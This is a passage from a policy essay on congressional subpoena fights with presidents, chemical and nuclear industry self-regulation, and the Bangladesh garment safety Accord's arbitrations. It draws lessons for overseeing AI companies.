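| Fired US attorneys, 2007–09 | White House records and testimony | Contempt vote and lawsuit | About two years | Much of it, after President Bush left office |
| Fast and Furious, 2011–19 | Justice Department records on a failed gun operation | Contempt vote and lawsuit | Over four years to a ruling, over seven to a settlement | A court order for records, then a settlement during the appeal |
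| Don McGahn, 2019–21 | Records and testimony from Trump's former White House counsel | Lawsuit | About two years | Limited testimony, after Trump left office |
| Mazars, 2019–20 | Trump's financial records | Subpoena to his accountants | Over a year to a ruling | Nothing by the time of the ruling, which sent the case back to a lower court |
| Trump's tax returns, 2019–22 | Returns held by the tax authority | Request under a statute, then a subpoena | Over three years | The returns, after Trump left office |

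In the AT&T case, the Justice Department sued to stop the company from complying with a House subpoena. The appeals court told the department and the House to negotiate. When that failed, the court proposed a framework for a deal and sent them back to negotiate again, without ruling out a decision of its own. The judges thought the Constitution left some boundaries between the branches unclear on purpose, so that the two would have to compromise. This is close to a pure case of bargaining in the shadow of the law, since the judges who might have to decide the case were also telling the parties to settle it.

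The outcome of the Environmental Protection Agency dispute depended much more on politics. Reagan told the agency's head, Anne Gorsuch, to withhold files on Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste. The House held Gorsuch in contempt, the prosecutor took no action, and a judge declined to intervene and urged the two branches to settle. Reagan then gave up the documents. He said a longer legal fight would make the public suspect that executive privilege was being used to hide wrongdoing.

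Even after the House got the papers, its Judiciary Committee investigated the Justice Department's part in the refusal and accused Theodore Olson, who had signed the 1984 opinion against prosecutions, of perjury. An independent counsel cleared Olson after a three-year inquiry. A former White House official later recalled raising legal objections in a different negotiation and hearing from congressional staff that the last person to talk that way had been Olson. Other government lawyers could see that a refusal might have personal consequences for them.

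In Operation Fast and Furious, federal agents failed to promptly seize illegally trafficked guns. The House subpoenaed records in October 2011, held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt in June 2012 and then sued. The judge took two years to order the Justice Department to list the documents it was withholding. In 2016 the judge ordered their release, but largely because the department's inspector general had already published much of the material. A committee seeking undisclosed information could not count on the same result.

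The McGahn case produced even less. The House wanted to question McGahn about whether Trump had tried to obstruct special counsel Robert Mueller's investigation. After more than two years of litigation, the courts had not conclusively settled whether the House could sue. Under the agreement that ended the case, McGahn testified only about information that was already public. The legal scholar Jonathan Shaub, whom Peterson quotes, thought the deal let the committee claim victory without "offering it anything of substance".

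*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) concerned the president's private finances, so executive privilege was not the main issue. The House Oversight Committee subpoenaed Trump's accounting firm, and Trump sued to block it. The Supreme Court told the lower court to consider:

- whether the legislative purpose justifies involving the president and the president's papers;
- whether the subpoena is broader than that purpose reasonably requires;
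- how far the subpoena would advance a legitimate legislative aim;
- what burdens it would place on the president.

These considerations made such subpoenas harder to enforce. Because there is no fixed way to weigh the considerations against one another, they also make a settlement less likely, just as vague promises do.

Even a clear rule did not guarantee a quick result. Federal law requires the tax authority to give the chair of the House Ways and Means Committee any tax return the chair requests in writing. The chair requested Trump's returns in April 2019, but the Treasury Secretary refused, saying that the committee had no legitimate legislative purpose. The committee did not receive the returns until November 2022.

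### Why refusing used to be costly

Peterson argues that committees long got most of what they wanted because refusing hurt presidents politically. After the Watergate scandal, journalists tended to treat a claim of privilege as evidence of a cover-up. Voters became suspicious, the president's ratings fell, and the Justice Department eventually offered a deal. This could happen even when the president's own party ran the committee. In 2001 a Republican chair demanded ten documents about corruption in the FBI's Boston office. President George W. Bush claimed privilege, then let the committee review six of them.

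Rozell's account of the 1991 Gulf War supports the same explanation. The House asked for information about US policy in the Gulf, and the first President Bush refused on national security grounds. The administration eventually provided summaries and some classified material from the CIA. Some members wanted more, but the war's popularity made it politically difficult to press harder. Courts were no less available to Congress than in the 1980s, but the public was less inclined to punish the president for keeping secrets than it had been then.

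Peterson thinks the political damage from refusing Congress largely disappeared under Trump. In 2017 the White House told agencies to ignore requests from congressional Democrats and answer only committee chairs, all of whom were Republicans. By June, Senate Democrats had counted over 100 unanswered letters. When Democrats took over the House committees in 2019, the administration resisted them as well. The House held two cabinet members in contempt over a plan to add a citizenship question to the census, but its committee never got the documents and testimony it needed.

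Peterson's main explanation is partisan media. Trump's supporters followed outlets that gave them little reason to object to the refusals, so his ratings did not suffer. Everyone could see the refusals, but the people whose support mattered most to Trump did not accept that he had done anything wrong. In the earlier formula for keeping a promise, this means that q, the chance of recognition, was low.

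Officials had also found a way to refuse without making the president take responsibility. Committees had begun issuing subpoenas earlier in negotiations, and officials complained that they had no time to decide whether a privilege claim was justified. The Justice Department responded by allowing "protective" claims, which let an agency miss the deadline while it considered the question. Rozell describes a similar practice in the Clinton White House, which withheld papers as "subject to a claim" of privilege without formally making one. These practices weakened Reagan's rule, which had been useful because it gave the public one person to blame.

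The evidence about media is only suggestive. Trump's ratings were stable through many controversies, so it is hard to tell whether voters would have punished these refusals in a different media environment. The dispute over fired US attorneys also began a decade before Trump took office. In that case, Peterson says, George W. Bush had little left to lose because he was near the end of his second term and his ratings were already at a historic low. If Peterson is right, political pressure can fail either because a president's supporters are loyal or because the president no longer needs them.

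### How much did the courts matter?

Balkin's *More on Executive Privilege* gives the courts a larger role. Borrowing Mnookin and Kornhauser's phrase, he argues that Congress and the president "always bargain in the shadow of the law". Martin agrees that the possibility of court proceedings is in the background of virtually every such negotiation.

As the US attorneys dispute began, Balkin predicted that Bush would compromise, because he was a lame duck out of favour with his own party and a defeat in court might wreck his administration. Instead, Bush claimed privilege and the House sued. A judge ruled that Harriet Miers, Bush's former counsel, had to testify. The appeals court put that ruling on hold and refused to hurry the case, reasoning that even a fast appeal would not finish before the House's term ended on 3 January 2009, when the subpoenas would expire. Peterson, considering the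 same president, thought a lame duck had little to fear, and the outcome fits that view better.

One wrong prediction does not refute Balkin's general claim. Bush's lawyers may have been thinking about the courts too, particularly how slow they were. If a ruling comes after the subpoena has expired, even a certain victory helps the committee little, and the settlement range shrinks much as it does when a court may not rule at all. The legal scholar Josh Chafetz concluded from the Miers case that future administrations now knew they could delay for years.

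Politics seems to explain outcomes before 2008 better than the courts do. Committees did well in those years even though the House had not yet filed a lawsuit of this kind and the Justice Department had ruled out prosecuting officials who followed a president's claim of executive privilege. After 2008, slow courts further weakened the committees' position, because a president who felt little political pressure could also use litigation to delay until time ran out.

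The earlier period can also be viewed less favourably. As Peterson summarises it, Shane's *Legal Disagreement and Negotiation in a Government of Laws* (1987) argued that Reagan's privilege claims exposed the lack of an orderly legal process for resolving such disputes. Committees usually won, but they did so through the pressure of publicity, which is a poor way to decide which documents should stay secret.

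Rozell spent decades defending flexible bargaining and told senators in 2021 that he doubted the value of early judicial intervention. By 2023 he described the process as "largely broken". He blames presidents of both parties, along with legislators who put party loyalty ahead of Congress's powers. In his account Trump is part of a longer trend, whereas Peterson finds little sign of a breakdown under Obama. Fast and Furious fits Rozell's account better, since the dispute took over four years to reach a ruling, which suggests the process was not working well.

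Christopher Schroeder, then head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told the same Senate subcommittee in 2022 that accommodation was working and that failures were exceptions. He could be right if all requests are counted, since routine ones rarely make the news. But oversight matters most when an administration badly wants to keep something secret, and a high rate of compliance with easy requests is weak evidence of how those cases turn out.

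Peterson would have Congress and the Justice Department each give a judge a detailed proposal. The judge would have to choose one of them, as arbitrators do in baseball salary disputes. Suppose a committee asks for 1,000 documents and the department offers 100. If the judge is likely to split the difference, at 550, the department can bring the result down to 500 by offering nothing. If the judge must pick one proposal, an offer of nothing will probably lose, so both sides have a reason to be moderate. Judges would also not need to invent a complicated settlement. However, Peterson accepts that the Supreme Court would first have to confirm that Congress can sue. Until it does, the department can keep delaying cases with the same procedural arguments.

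### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

A dispute over the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, tested what a nearly united Congress can do. In November 2025 the House voted 427–1 for a law requiring the department to publish the files within 30 days, as JURIST's *US dispatch* (2026) recounts. By the deadline the department had released only a small fraction, much of it heavily redacted, but it maintained that it was complying. Thomas Massie, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, who had led the push for the law, began drafting an inherent contempt case against Attorney General Pam Bondi. Massie told CBS that this was the quickest route because it "doesn't require going through the courts", according to Fortune (2025).

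The House Oversight Committee subpoenaed Pam Bondi in March 2026, after a vote that five Republicans supported. Bondi then left office, and the Justice Department said she would not appear on 14 April because the subpoena had been addressed to her as attorney general, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ says Bondi won't appear for House deposition over Epstein files* (2026). Democrats later filed a contempt resolution. Forty-five minutes after that, committee Republicans announced a new date for her testimony, according to International Business Times UK's *GOP Scrambles to Schedule Pam Bondi's Testimony*. The timing suggests that the threat of a contempt vote still had some effect, though Republicans may already have been arranging the date.

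Partisanship alone does not seem to explain this dispute. Republicans and Democrats agreed almost unanimously, the president signed the law, and the department still missed the deadline by a wide margin. The department had a legal duty to comply but faced no quick penalty for ignoring it.

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. To prepare, the White House has hired about 15 more lawyers, and it has declined to promise that it will obey subpoenas. Its counsel, Will Scharf, believes that executive privilege may cover company executives who have been in contact with Trump, according to Political Wire's *White House Won't Commit to Obeying Subpoenas* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Scharf has warned Robert Garcia, who is due to chair the House Oversight Committee, that threats of abusive oversight could lead to criminal investigation.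 The Justice Department sent similar letters to other leading Democrats, as News From The States reported in *Democrats plan investigations of Trump* (2026). In the 1980s, by contrast, the executive's lawyers had to worry that a document dispute might end in a criminal inquiry.

On 20 November, Trump extended the dispute to private companies. ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026) describes an executive order requiring contractors to tell the White House at once when Congress asks about their work or communications with the executive branch, and to withhold whatever the administration considers privileged. A contractor that refuses could lose its contracts and its right to bid for new ones, although *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026) notes that the penalties are not automatic and that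 agencies must consider what enforcement is appropriate. The order covers roughly 100,000 companies and their subcontractors.

*Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority* (Tillipman, 2026) describes the contractors' choice as one between an existential business risk now and contempt proceedings later. Suppose Brackwater, the invented AI company, earns 100 a year from federal contracts and has a 50% chance of losing a year's revenue if it ignores the White House. If defying Congress carries a 10% chance of a penalty of 100, Brackwater expects to lose 50 by helping the committee and only 10 by refusing. To change that decision, Congress would have to raise the penalty above 500 or its probability above 50%.

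### What carries over to AI companies

Congress has many ways to pressure the president without going to court, including some that Balkin lists: riders on spending bills, delays to legislation the president wants and refusals to approve appointments. None of these works the same way on a private AI company, which does not depend on Congress for its basic budget or need senators to confirm its managers. Congress can threaten a company with new laws, steer public money away from it or summon its executives to a televised hearing. Those threats may be weak if the company has few public contracts and its customers do not follow hearings.

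The success of congressional committees in the 1980s and 1990s is therefore a poor reason to expect AI companies to answer letters that have no legal force. Those committees could manage without an enforceable remedy because they had other leverage, most of which does not apply to private firms. The 100 letters that went unanswered in 2017 may be the more relevant precedent. The legislators who sent them were in the minority and had neither subpoena power nor control of a committee, so the agencies faced little consequence for ignoring them.

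But a company is in a weaker legal position than a president. It has no executive privilege, and the Justice Department's policy against prosecuting officials who follow the president's privilege claim was not written to protect ordinary businesses. The four *Mazars* considerations concern a president's papers, so a company defending its own files has to rely on the usual limits on subpoenas. Martin advises private recipients of subpoenas to engage in good faith, review documents one by one and keep a written record of their efforts to comply. A company has more reason to take that advice if it thinks prosecutors might act, but Martin considers criminal contempt largely ineffective when the administration sympathises with the witness. An AI company with close ties to the White House might therefore be nearly as safe from prosecution as an official.

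The executive may also try to stop a company from giving Congress information. In the AT&T case, the Justice Department went to court to keep the company's papers from the House. The November 2026 order could let the White House do something similar without a lawsuit, since its wording would cover any AI company with a federal contract. If a committee asked how a model had behaved in government use, the developer might be willing to answer but afraid of losing its contracts.

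Delay could damage AI oversight even more, because companies often replace their models within months and even the quickest of the seven disputes took months. The agencies and governments that sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 face the same problem, so a firm deadline may help them more than a larger fine.

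## Chemical makers and nuclear operators: two industries that policed themselves

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical makers later responded with Responsible Care, a programme of shared safety and environmental rules. After a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, the owners of American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

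Companies ran both programmes themselves, and no law required them to. Yet Responsible Care seems not to have reduced its members' pollution in its first decade, while INPO has a reputation for being very effective. INPO had inspectors, an insurer and a government regulator to back it up, and Responsible Care at first had none of these. This probably explains much of the difference, although there is much less evidence that INPO worked than that Responsible Care did not.

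### What Responsible Care asked of its members

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies. A careless company's accidents therefore hurt careful companies too, and a careful company could do little about it alone.

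In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes covering over 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies should organise but let them decide how much to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

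Each year companies graded their own progress and sent the association a report, signed by the chief executive, that no outsider had to check. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this leniency, since it often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

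Membership may even have made bad performance harder to spot, an effect that King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". If every company responds to public pressure in its own way, outsiders can learn from the differences. Once they all sign the same code, they look alike, and after an accident a member can point to the programme as evidence that it was not negligent. In the earlier formula for keeping a promise, a pledge like this lowers q, the chance that outsiders recognise a breach. The pledge protects a careless company most when outsiders cannot independently measure what the company does.

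### Did members pollute less?

For pollution, outsiders did have a way to measure. Since 1987 American factories have had to report their emissions of toxic chemicals to the government. The chemical industry's total, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the following decade, which could easily pass for proof that Responsible Care worked. But companies outside the programme cut their emissions too. King and Lenox therefore compared members with non-members, as did Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*

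| | King and Lenox | Gamper-Rabindran and Finger |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms, 1987–96 | 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms, 1988–2001 |
| Comparison group | Chemical firms outside the programme | Statistically equivalent plants of firms outside the programme |
| Outcome | Yearly change in toxicity-weighted emissions, relative to plants of similar size and type | Toxicity-weighted pollution |
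| Main result | Members improved more slowly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation of firms' yearly changes | Members' plants polluted 15.9% more |

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. On this measure, members improved slightly more slowly than non-members from 1990 to 1996.

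King and Lenox also found that after 1990, with the programme under way, non-members' annual rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. They suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing public attention to the companies that had not joined.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement after 1990 was no longer statistically significant. That method depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect in either direction.

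A bigger worry is that companies chose whether to join. Members tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than other firms in the same line of business. Suppose a company with old plants would cut its emissions by 2% a year on its own, but cuts them by 4% as a member. A company with modern plants stays out and cuts its emissions by 6%. The programme has doubled the member's rate of improvement, but a simple comparison shows the member 2 percentage points behind. Selection can also make a programme look more effective than it is, if companies that already plan to clean up join to get credit for it.

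Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this problem by finding factors that influenced a company's decision to join but had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. An earlier version of their paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join Responsible Care, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from the programme.

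This method works only if Dow's response in New Jersey doesn't affect its plants in Louisiana. It would make Responsible Care look better than it was if Dow used a cleaner process from New Jersey at its other plants, and worse if Dow moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana. The researchers ran statistical checks for such problems but couldn't rule them out entirely.

A 15.9% increase from joining the programme would cancel nearly four years of progress, because pollution across all the plants in the sample fell by only about 4% a year. However, the earlier version of the study, with a somewhat different sample, found no average effect in most of its analyses and a 7–9% increase in pollution per employee in a few. Together, the two versions make it fairly safe to conclude that Responsible Care did not reduce its members' pollution, but I am much less confident that the programme raised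 it.

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same years and found that membership made accidents less likely. The difference from the emissions result makes sense if companies mostly followed the advice that also served their own interests. An explosion damages the company's own plant and attracts public attention, whereas slightly higher emissions do the company little harm and few people notice them. A voluntary code can spread useful know-how without enforcement, but it is much less likely to make companies give up something they would rather keep.

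The industry eventually added outside checks. In 2002 Yosie defended the programme in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme included third-party verification. Certification by outside auditors became mandatory for members in 2005. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. The pollution studies above end in 1996 and 2001, so they don't show whether certification solved the problem.

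### How the nuclear institute puts pressure on its members

Like chemical makers, nuclear operators shared a reputation, but they had a more direct financial stake in one another's safety. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective than…*, points out that the plants were in effect one another's insurers under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, also says in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* that utilities supported INPO because each one's actions affected all the others. The utilities oversaw the institute but gave it enough authority to press individual members to change.

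INPO sends teams to each plant to watch people work and compare what they see with its standards. One inspection in 1985 found 431 shortfalls, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. The team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive, and INPO gives the plant an overall rating. In the 1980s the worst rating was a 5, and plants with poor ratings could expect extra visits.

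INPO keeps its ratings from the public but is known for showing them to the industry's chief executives at their meetings. The executives still gather for an INPO conference, where the NRC's chair spoke in November 2025 (*Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, Nuclear News, 2026). King and Lenox note that such a comparison can embarrass a lagging company even in private. In the nuclear industry, the other executives also have good reason to be angry with that company, since an accident at a badly run plant could threaten their own businesses.

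Embarrassment alone would not stop a utility from leaving INPO. But *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) explains that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities jointly own, requires its members to belong to INPO. In the model of medieval merchants, a private judge can't impose a penalty larger than what membership is worth. The utilities made INPO membership worth much more by tying insurance to it.

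The strongest pressure on nuclear operators comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant. King and Lenox repeat a description of the commission as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By their account, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had shared its assessments with the commission only twice.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how these pressures worked together, and how slowly. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote the company's board a history of the institute's warnings. The company's president, Austin (1988), then forwarded it to the NRC.

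INPO found clear signs of decline at the plant in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later it gave the plant INPO's worst rating, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Pate thought the managers' response was defensive. In April 1986, INPO sent another team and Pate met privately with the company's two top executives. The rating improved one step, to 4, that autumn. The NRC was also worried, and its chair met the chief executive in November.

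None of this uncovered how bad things were. In late 1986 the company had hired six General Electric engineers to help make the control room more professional. The engineers complained to management about the operators' behaviour, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC. On 24 March 1987 the commission received a report that operators had been seen sleeping on duty, and a week later it ordered the plant to close, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987).

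The commission's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that it "no longer had reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. The company therefore had to show that it could be trusted, without the commission having to prove that anyone had been harmed. This is a big advantage for a regulator when the evidence is incomplete.

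Philadelphia Electric was not very open with INPO even after the shutdown. In December 1987 a member of an industry panel advising the company asked it to show INPO the records of its internal investigation, and the company refused. Pate then telephoned the chief operating officer and insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts. Three days later an INPO manager read about seven inches of documents at the company's headquarters. The documents described problems more serious than the company had reported, including one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. INPO had no power to subpoena the records, but the company was trying to reopen a plant and probably needed to stay on good terms with INPO.

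Pate wrote to the board that the operators' behaviour was an embarrassment "to the industry and to the nation" and that senior management bore overall responsibility. He also asked the company, on INPO's behalf, to share the letter with its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. Austin resigned in February 1988 and the chief executive retired in April. Three Mile Island Alert attributes the chief executive's departure to INPO's criticism.

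The NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million and 33 operators $500 to $1,000 each, the first time it had penalised individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, or 200 times its proposed fine, according to Three Mile Island Alert's chronology. That total includes $168 million for replacement electricity and a $46 million penalty from the state. The commission voted in April 1989 to let the plant restart after the company said it had made radical changes, the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported.

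Trout, drawing on Joseph Rees's history of INPO, writes that the institute orchestrated the two executives' removal by sharing the warnings they had not acted on. The timing suggests that INPO could not have done this alone. It had been warning the executives privately since 1984, but they kept their jobs until the NRC's order was costing the company millions of dollars a month. INPO's contribution was to show the directors three years of evidence that headquarters was at fault as well as the operators.

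### Did the institute make reactors safer?

The American nuclear industry's record has improved a lot since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. No American power reactor has melted down since then, and reactors run much more reliably. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Reliability is not the same as safety, but a plant that often breaks down gives its operators more chances to make a dangerous mistake.

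It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Nearly every nuclear utility joined, so there is no group of non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention the same difficulty in other concentrated industries, where almost all firms tend to join a self-regulation program at once. The NRC also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience.

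The absence of meltdowns is weak evidence that INPO made reactors safer, because meltdowns are so rare. Suppose that without INPO, there would be an average of one meltdown per 5,000 years of running a reactor. A hundred reactors running for 40 years would have a 45% chance of avoiding a meltdown. If INPO had halved the risk, the chance would be 67%, so a clean record would be only about 1.5 times as likely with an effective institute as without one.

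Trout reports that Rees and other commentators found INPO very effective, and they may well be right. INPO's inspectors identified Peach Bottom as a badly run plant years before the regulator closed it. But these judgements are based on observing how INPO works, and nobody has been able to test them as King and Lenox tested Responsible Care.

### Watching companies and threatening them

A study of many industries gives a better idea of whether regulators make self-regulation work. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied a sample of American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, using data from 1993 to 2003. They asked which of the facilities that had committed to regulate themselves went on to improve their compliance.

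Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep them, which fits Peach Bottom, where years of inspections and warnings changed little.

The result on threats seems to conflict with the theory that companies keep voluntary agreements because they fear something worse. One explanation is that a threat changes who makes promises. Companies that volunteer without being threatened probably have some interest in improving, but a threat may also bring in companies that only want the pressure to stop. Threats could then produce more promises but a lower rate of follow-through, even if they made no company behave worse.

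We also can't conclude that watching is enough, because the Clean Air Act bound all these facilities and the regulators watching them could punish violations. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement. In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, Short suggests that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs", which is plausible, but people who can only publicise a violation may have less effect than an inspector whose agency can fine the company.

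### How far AI companies resemble nuclear operators

AI companies share the nuclear industry's most important reason to cooperate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation. There are also only a few leading developers, so they should find it easier to watch one another than the chemical association's roughly 180 members did.

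But AI companies compete far more directly than nuclear utilities did. In the 1980s a utility usually had a local monopoly, and state regulators controlled its prices. An operator in Pennsylvania would lose no customers by telling one in Georgia how it had nearly caused an accident. An AI company that shares a safety method may help a rival catch up, and one that delays a model for extra tests may lose business to a company that doesn't.

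AI developers also have no equivalent of the utilities' joint insurer. A nuclear utility that left INPO could lose its insurance, while an AI company would lose some goodwill by leaving a safety institute. In a 2025 article, Trout proposes an insurance mandate to create a specialised insurer for catastrophic AI risks, ideally owned jointly by the developers, and argues that such an insurer is unlikely to form by default. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the subject, although it did not fund the article. The nuclear precedent partly supports the proposal, since insurance kept utilities in INPO but did not make Philadelphia Electric fix the problems at Peach Bottom.

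The lack of a licensing regulator is probably the most important difference. Companies in the United States don't need a licence to run an AI model, so no agency can revoke one because it has lost confidence in their managers. Anyone proposing an AI standards body modelled on INPO has to explain what would replace the NRC. An institute could still inspect companies and write severe letters to their boards, but Philadelphia Electric's executives ignored that kind of criticism until the NRC closed their plant.

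Both the race model and the costs at Peach Bottom suggest that a power to suspend AI models might also work better than fines. But speed would be a problem. Even with inspectors, an insurer and a licensing regulator, the Peach Bottom shutdown came 27 months after INPO's warning in December 1984. An AI company could release several new models in that time.

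## Bangladesh garment factories: a voluntary agreement with binding arbitration

AI companies have no licensing regulator, but they could create an adjudicator by signing a contract that lets another party take them to arbitration. In arbitration, privately chosen judges decide a dispute and ordinary courts enforce the result. Clothing brands signed a contract like this, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), in May 2013, three weeks after the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. No law made them sign, but once they had, trade unions could bring a claim against any brand that broke the agreement.

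About 200 brands eventually joined the Accord. Walmart, Target and other companies, mostly American, refused and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Eastern Eye's *Retailers, unions extend worker safety accord in Bangladesh* describes the Alliance as having similar functions "but without legal enforcement". Both groups of companies were responding to the same disaster at the same time, but only the Accord included arbitration.

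### What each group signed

The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety's *Members Agreement* has much the same aims as the Accord but differs on most of the points that affect enforcement.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Brands and two global union federations | Companies only |
| Main duty | Make suppliers complete repairs by fixed deadlines, and drop those that refuse | Don't buy from factories that the member itself considers unsafe |
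| Inspectors | Staff under an independent chief inspector | Approved inspectors, whom members pick from a list |
| Help with repairs | Agree prices that let factories afford them, or help in another way | Optional loans |
| Cost of running the scheme | Up to $500,000 a year per company | Up to $1 million a year per company |
| Leaving early | No exit clause in the five-year term | Allowed, usually for a fee |
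| Publication | Full report on each factory within six weeks | Full reports for members, and a monthly public list of factories, problems and progress |
| Who could bring a claim | Any party, including the unions | Nobody outside; members had only the process in the bylaws |

The Alliance's contract had some force, because a top-tier company that left within its first year would owe $3 million on top of the $2 million it had already paid. But a member that stayed and let its suppliers miss their repair deadlines owed nothing extra under the agreement, and members waived any claim against one another. The Accord made it harder for a brand to judge its own conduct, because the chief inspector decided which repairs a factory needed and the brand then had to insist on them.

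Both schemes kept secret which brands bought from which factories, so a newspaper could report that a factory had no fire doors but not whose clothes it made.

### How the unions used the arbitration clause

A union first had to take a complaint to a committee of three brand representatives, three union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote, and either side could then appeal to arbitration. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award, with help from the New York Convention, a treaty under which countries enforce foreign arbitration awards. A brand therefore couldn't escape a penalty by walking away, as a cheat could in the model of medieval merchants.

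Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* pointed out that the clause named no governing law, arbitration rules or seat (the place whose courts supervise an arbitration). If a brand refused to take part, the unions would have had no obvious court to turn to.

In July and October 2016, the union federations IndustriALL and UNI brought claims against two global brands. They alleged that the brands had failed to make suppliers carry out repairs on time or negotiate terms that let the suppliers pay for them. The unions wanted a declaration that the brands had broken the Accord, money for repairs held in escrow, and hazard pay for workers. Both brands denied the allegations.

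The committee had been unable to decide either complaint. In the second case, its three union representatives found that the charge had merit, but its three brand representatives disagreed. The brands then argued that the unions could not appeal because there was no decision to appeal. If this argument had succeeded, the brand representatives could have blocked any future claim by voting together.

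The three arbitrators rejected the argument in September 2017. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), they reasoned that the clause did not specify what a decision had to contain, and that a 21-day limit hardly suggested a long written judgment. They found it sufficient that the committee had investigated both complaints and told the parties that the unions could go to arbitration.

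The brands were also fairly cooperative. They called the clause potentially unworkable but agreed to use standard United Nations rules for these disputes only. Both sides accepted The Hague as the seat, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2017). A more stubborn company might have spent years disputing whether a tribunal could exist, much as the Justice Department disputes whether Congress can sue.

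### The settlements

Neither case reached a ruling on whether the brand had broken its promise. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018) records that the arbitrators told the parties to hand over documents by 21 November 2017. Two days later, the first brand and the unions suspended their case, and they had settled by 15 December. According to Covington (2018), the law firm that represented the unions, the second brand settled on 17 January 2018, eight days after the unions filed their reply. A hearing was due in March.

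The settlements look like bargaining in the shadow of the law. The September ruling removed the brands' best chance of avoiding a decision, and each further step would have cost them money and forced them to disclose more. The timing doesn't prove that this is why they settled, but it is hard to think of another reason for both to settle within four and a half months of the ruling.

The second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or about $13,000 per factory, and $300,000 to a fund for the unions' work, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). Dzida, Staes Polet and colleagues explain in *Update on Bangladesh Accord and Landmark Arbitration Rulings* that the first brand's terms were confidential. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) gives the total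 for both brands only as "more than US$2.3 million", so it is unclear how much the first brand paid.

The unions thus obtained a penalty, but no ruling on whether the brands had broken the agreement. The arbitrators kept the brands' names secret, so customers could not punish them, and other brands never learned how the arbitrators interpreted the duty to make repairs affordable. A published ruling might have influenced the other signatories more than the private settlement did.

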